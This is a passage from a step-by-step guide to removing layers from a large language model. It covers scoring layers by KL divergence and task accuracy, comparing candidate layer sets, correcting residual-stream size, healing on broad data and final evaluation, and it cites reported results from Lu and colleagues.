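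2. Delete each layer in turn and measure KL divergence and perplexity on a few hundred passages of mixed text, including code and math. If the plan is to remove only part of each layer, test partial cuts instead. Protect the layers whose removal causes severe damage. A small sample can mislead here. With Taylor scores, Lu and colleagues got the same eight layers from 1, 5 or 10 samples but a different eight from 30 or 50, and accuracy after healing was 36% with the first set and 55% with the second. General text can also hide a layer that matters for one task, as with layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, whose loss barely changed perplexity but halved the math score.

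3. Delete each remaining layer again and test the tasks themselves. A cosine score is a weak substitute, since *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* found that it predicts the damage poorly. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and with 400 questions by about 5. This step can't show what happens when several layers are missing, or reveal a layer whose work others take over.

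4. Build several candidate sets and test each one as a whole. Include the layers with the lowest scores, a set rescored after each deletion, a block of deep layers that leaves out the last one, and a few random sets for comparison. Judge them on the tasks and on a second kind of text, because a set can fit the calibration text too closely. The best of a handful of sets may still be far from the best of several million.

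5. Correct the size of the residual stream, then test the best sets again before any healing. This costs almost nothing and shows how much of the damage was a mismatch in size. It can't replace lost information.

6. Heal the chosen model on broad data, such as the full model's own answers to varied prompts. Narrow data can backfire. When Lu and colleagues healed a pruned Llama on MMLU's training questions, it scored 58.9% on MMLU itself, compared with 67.5% after healing on Dolly, a set of general instructions. Healing can also raise scores on familiar benchmarks without restoring what the model lost.

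7. Run the questions set aside in step 1, and add short tests of arithmetic, bracket matching and confidence calibration. Compare the result with a version that lost fewer layers and with an unpruned model that had the same healing. If the written answers are much worse than the multiple-choice scores suggest, put some layers back and repeat from step 4.
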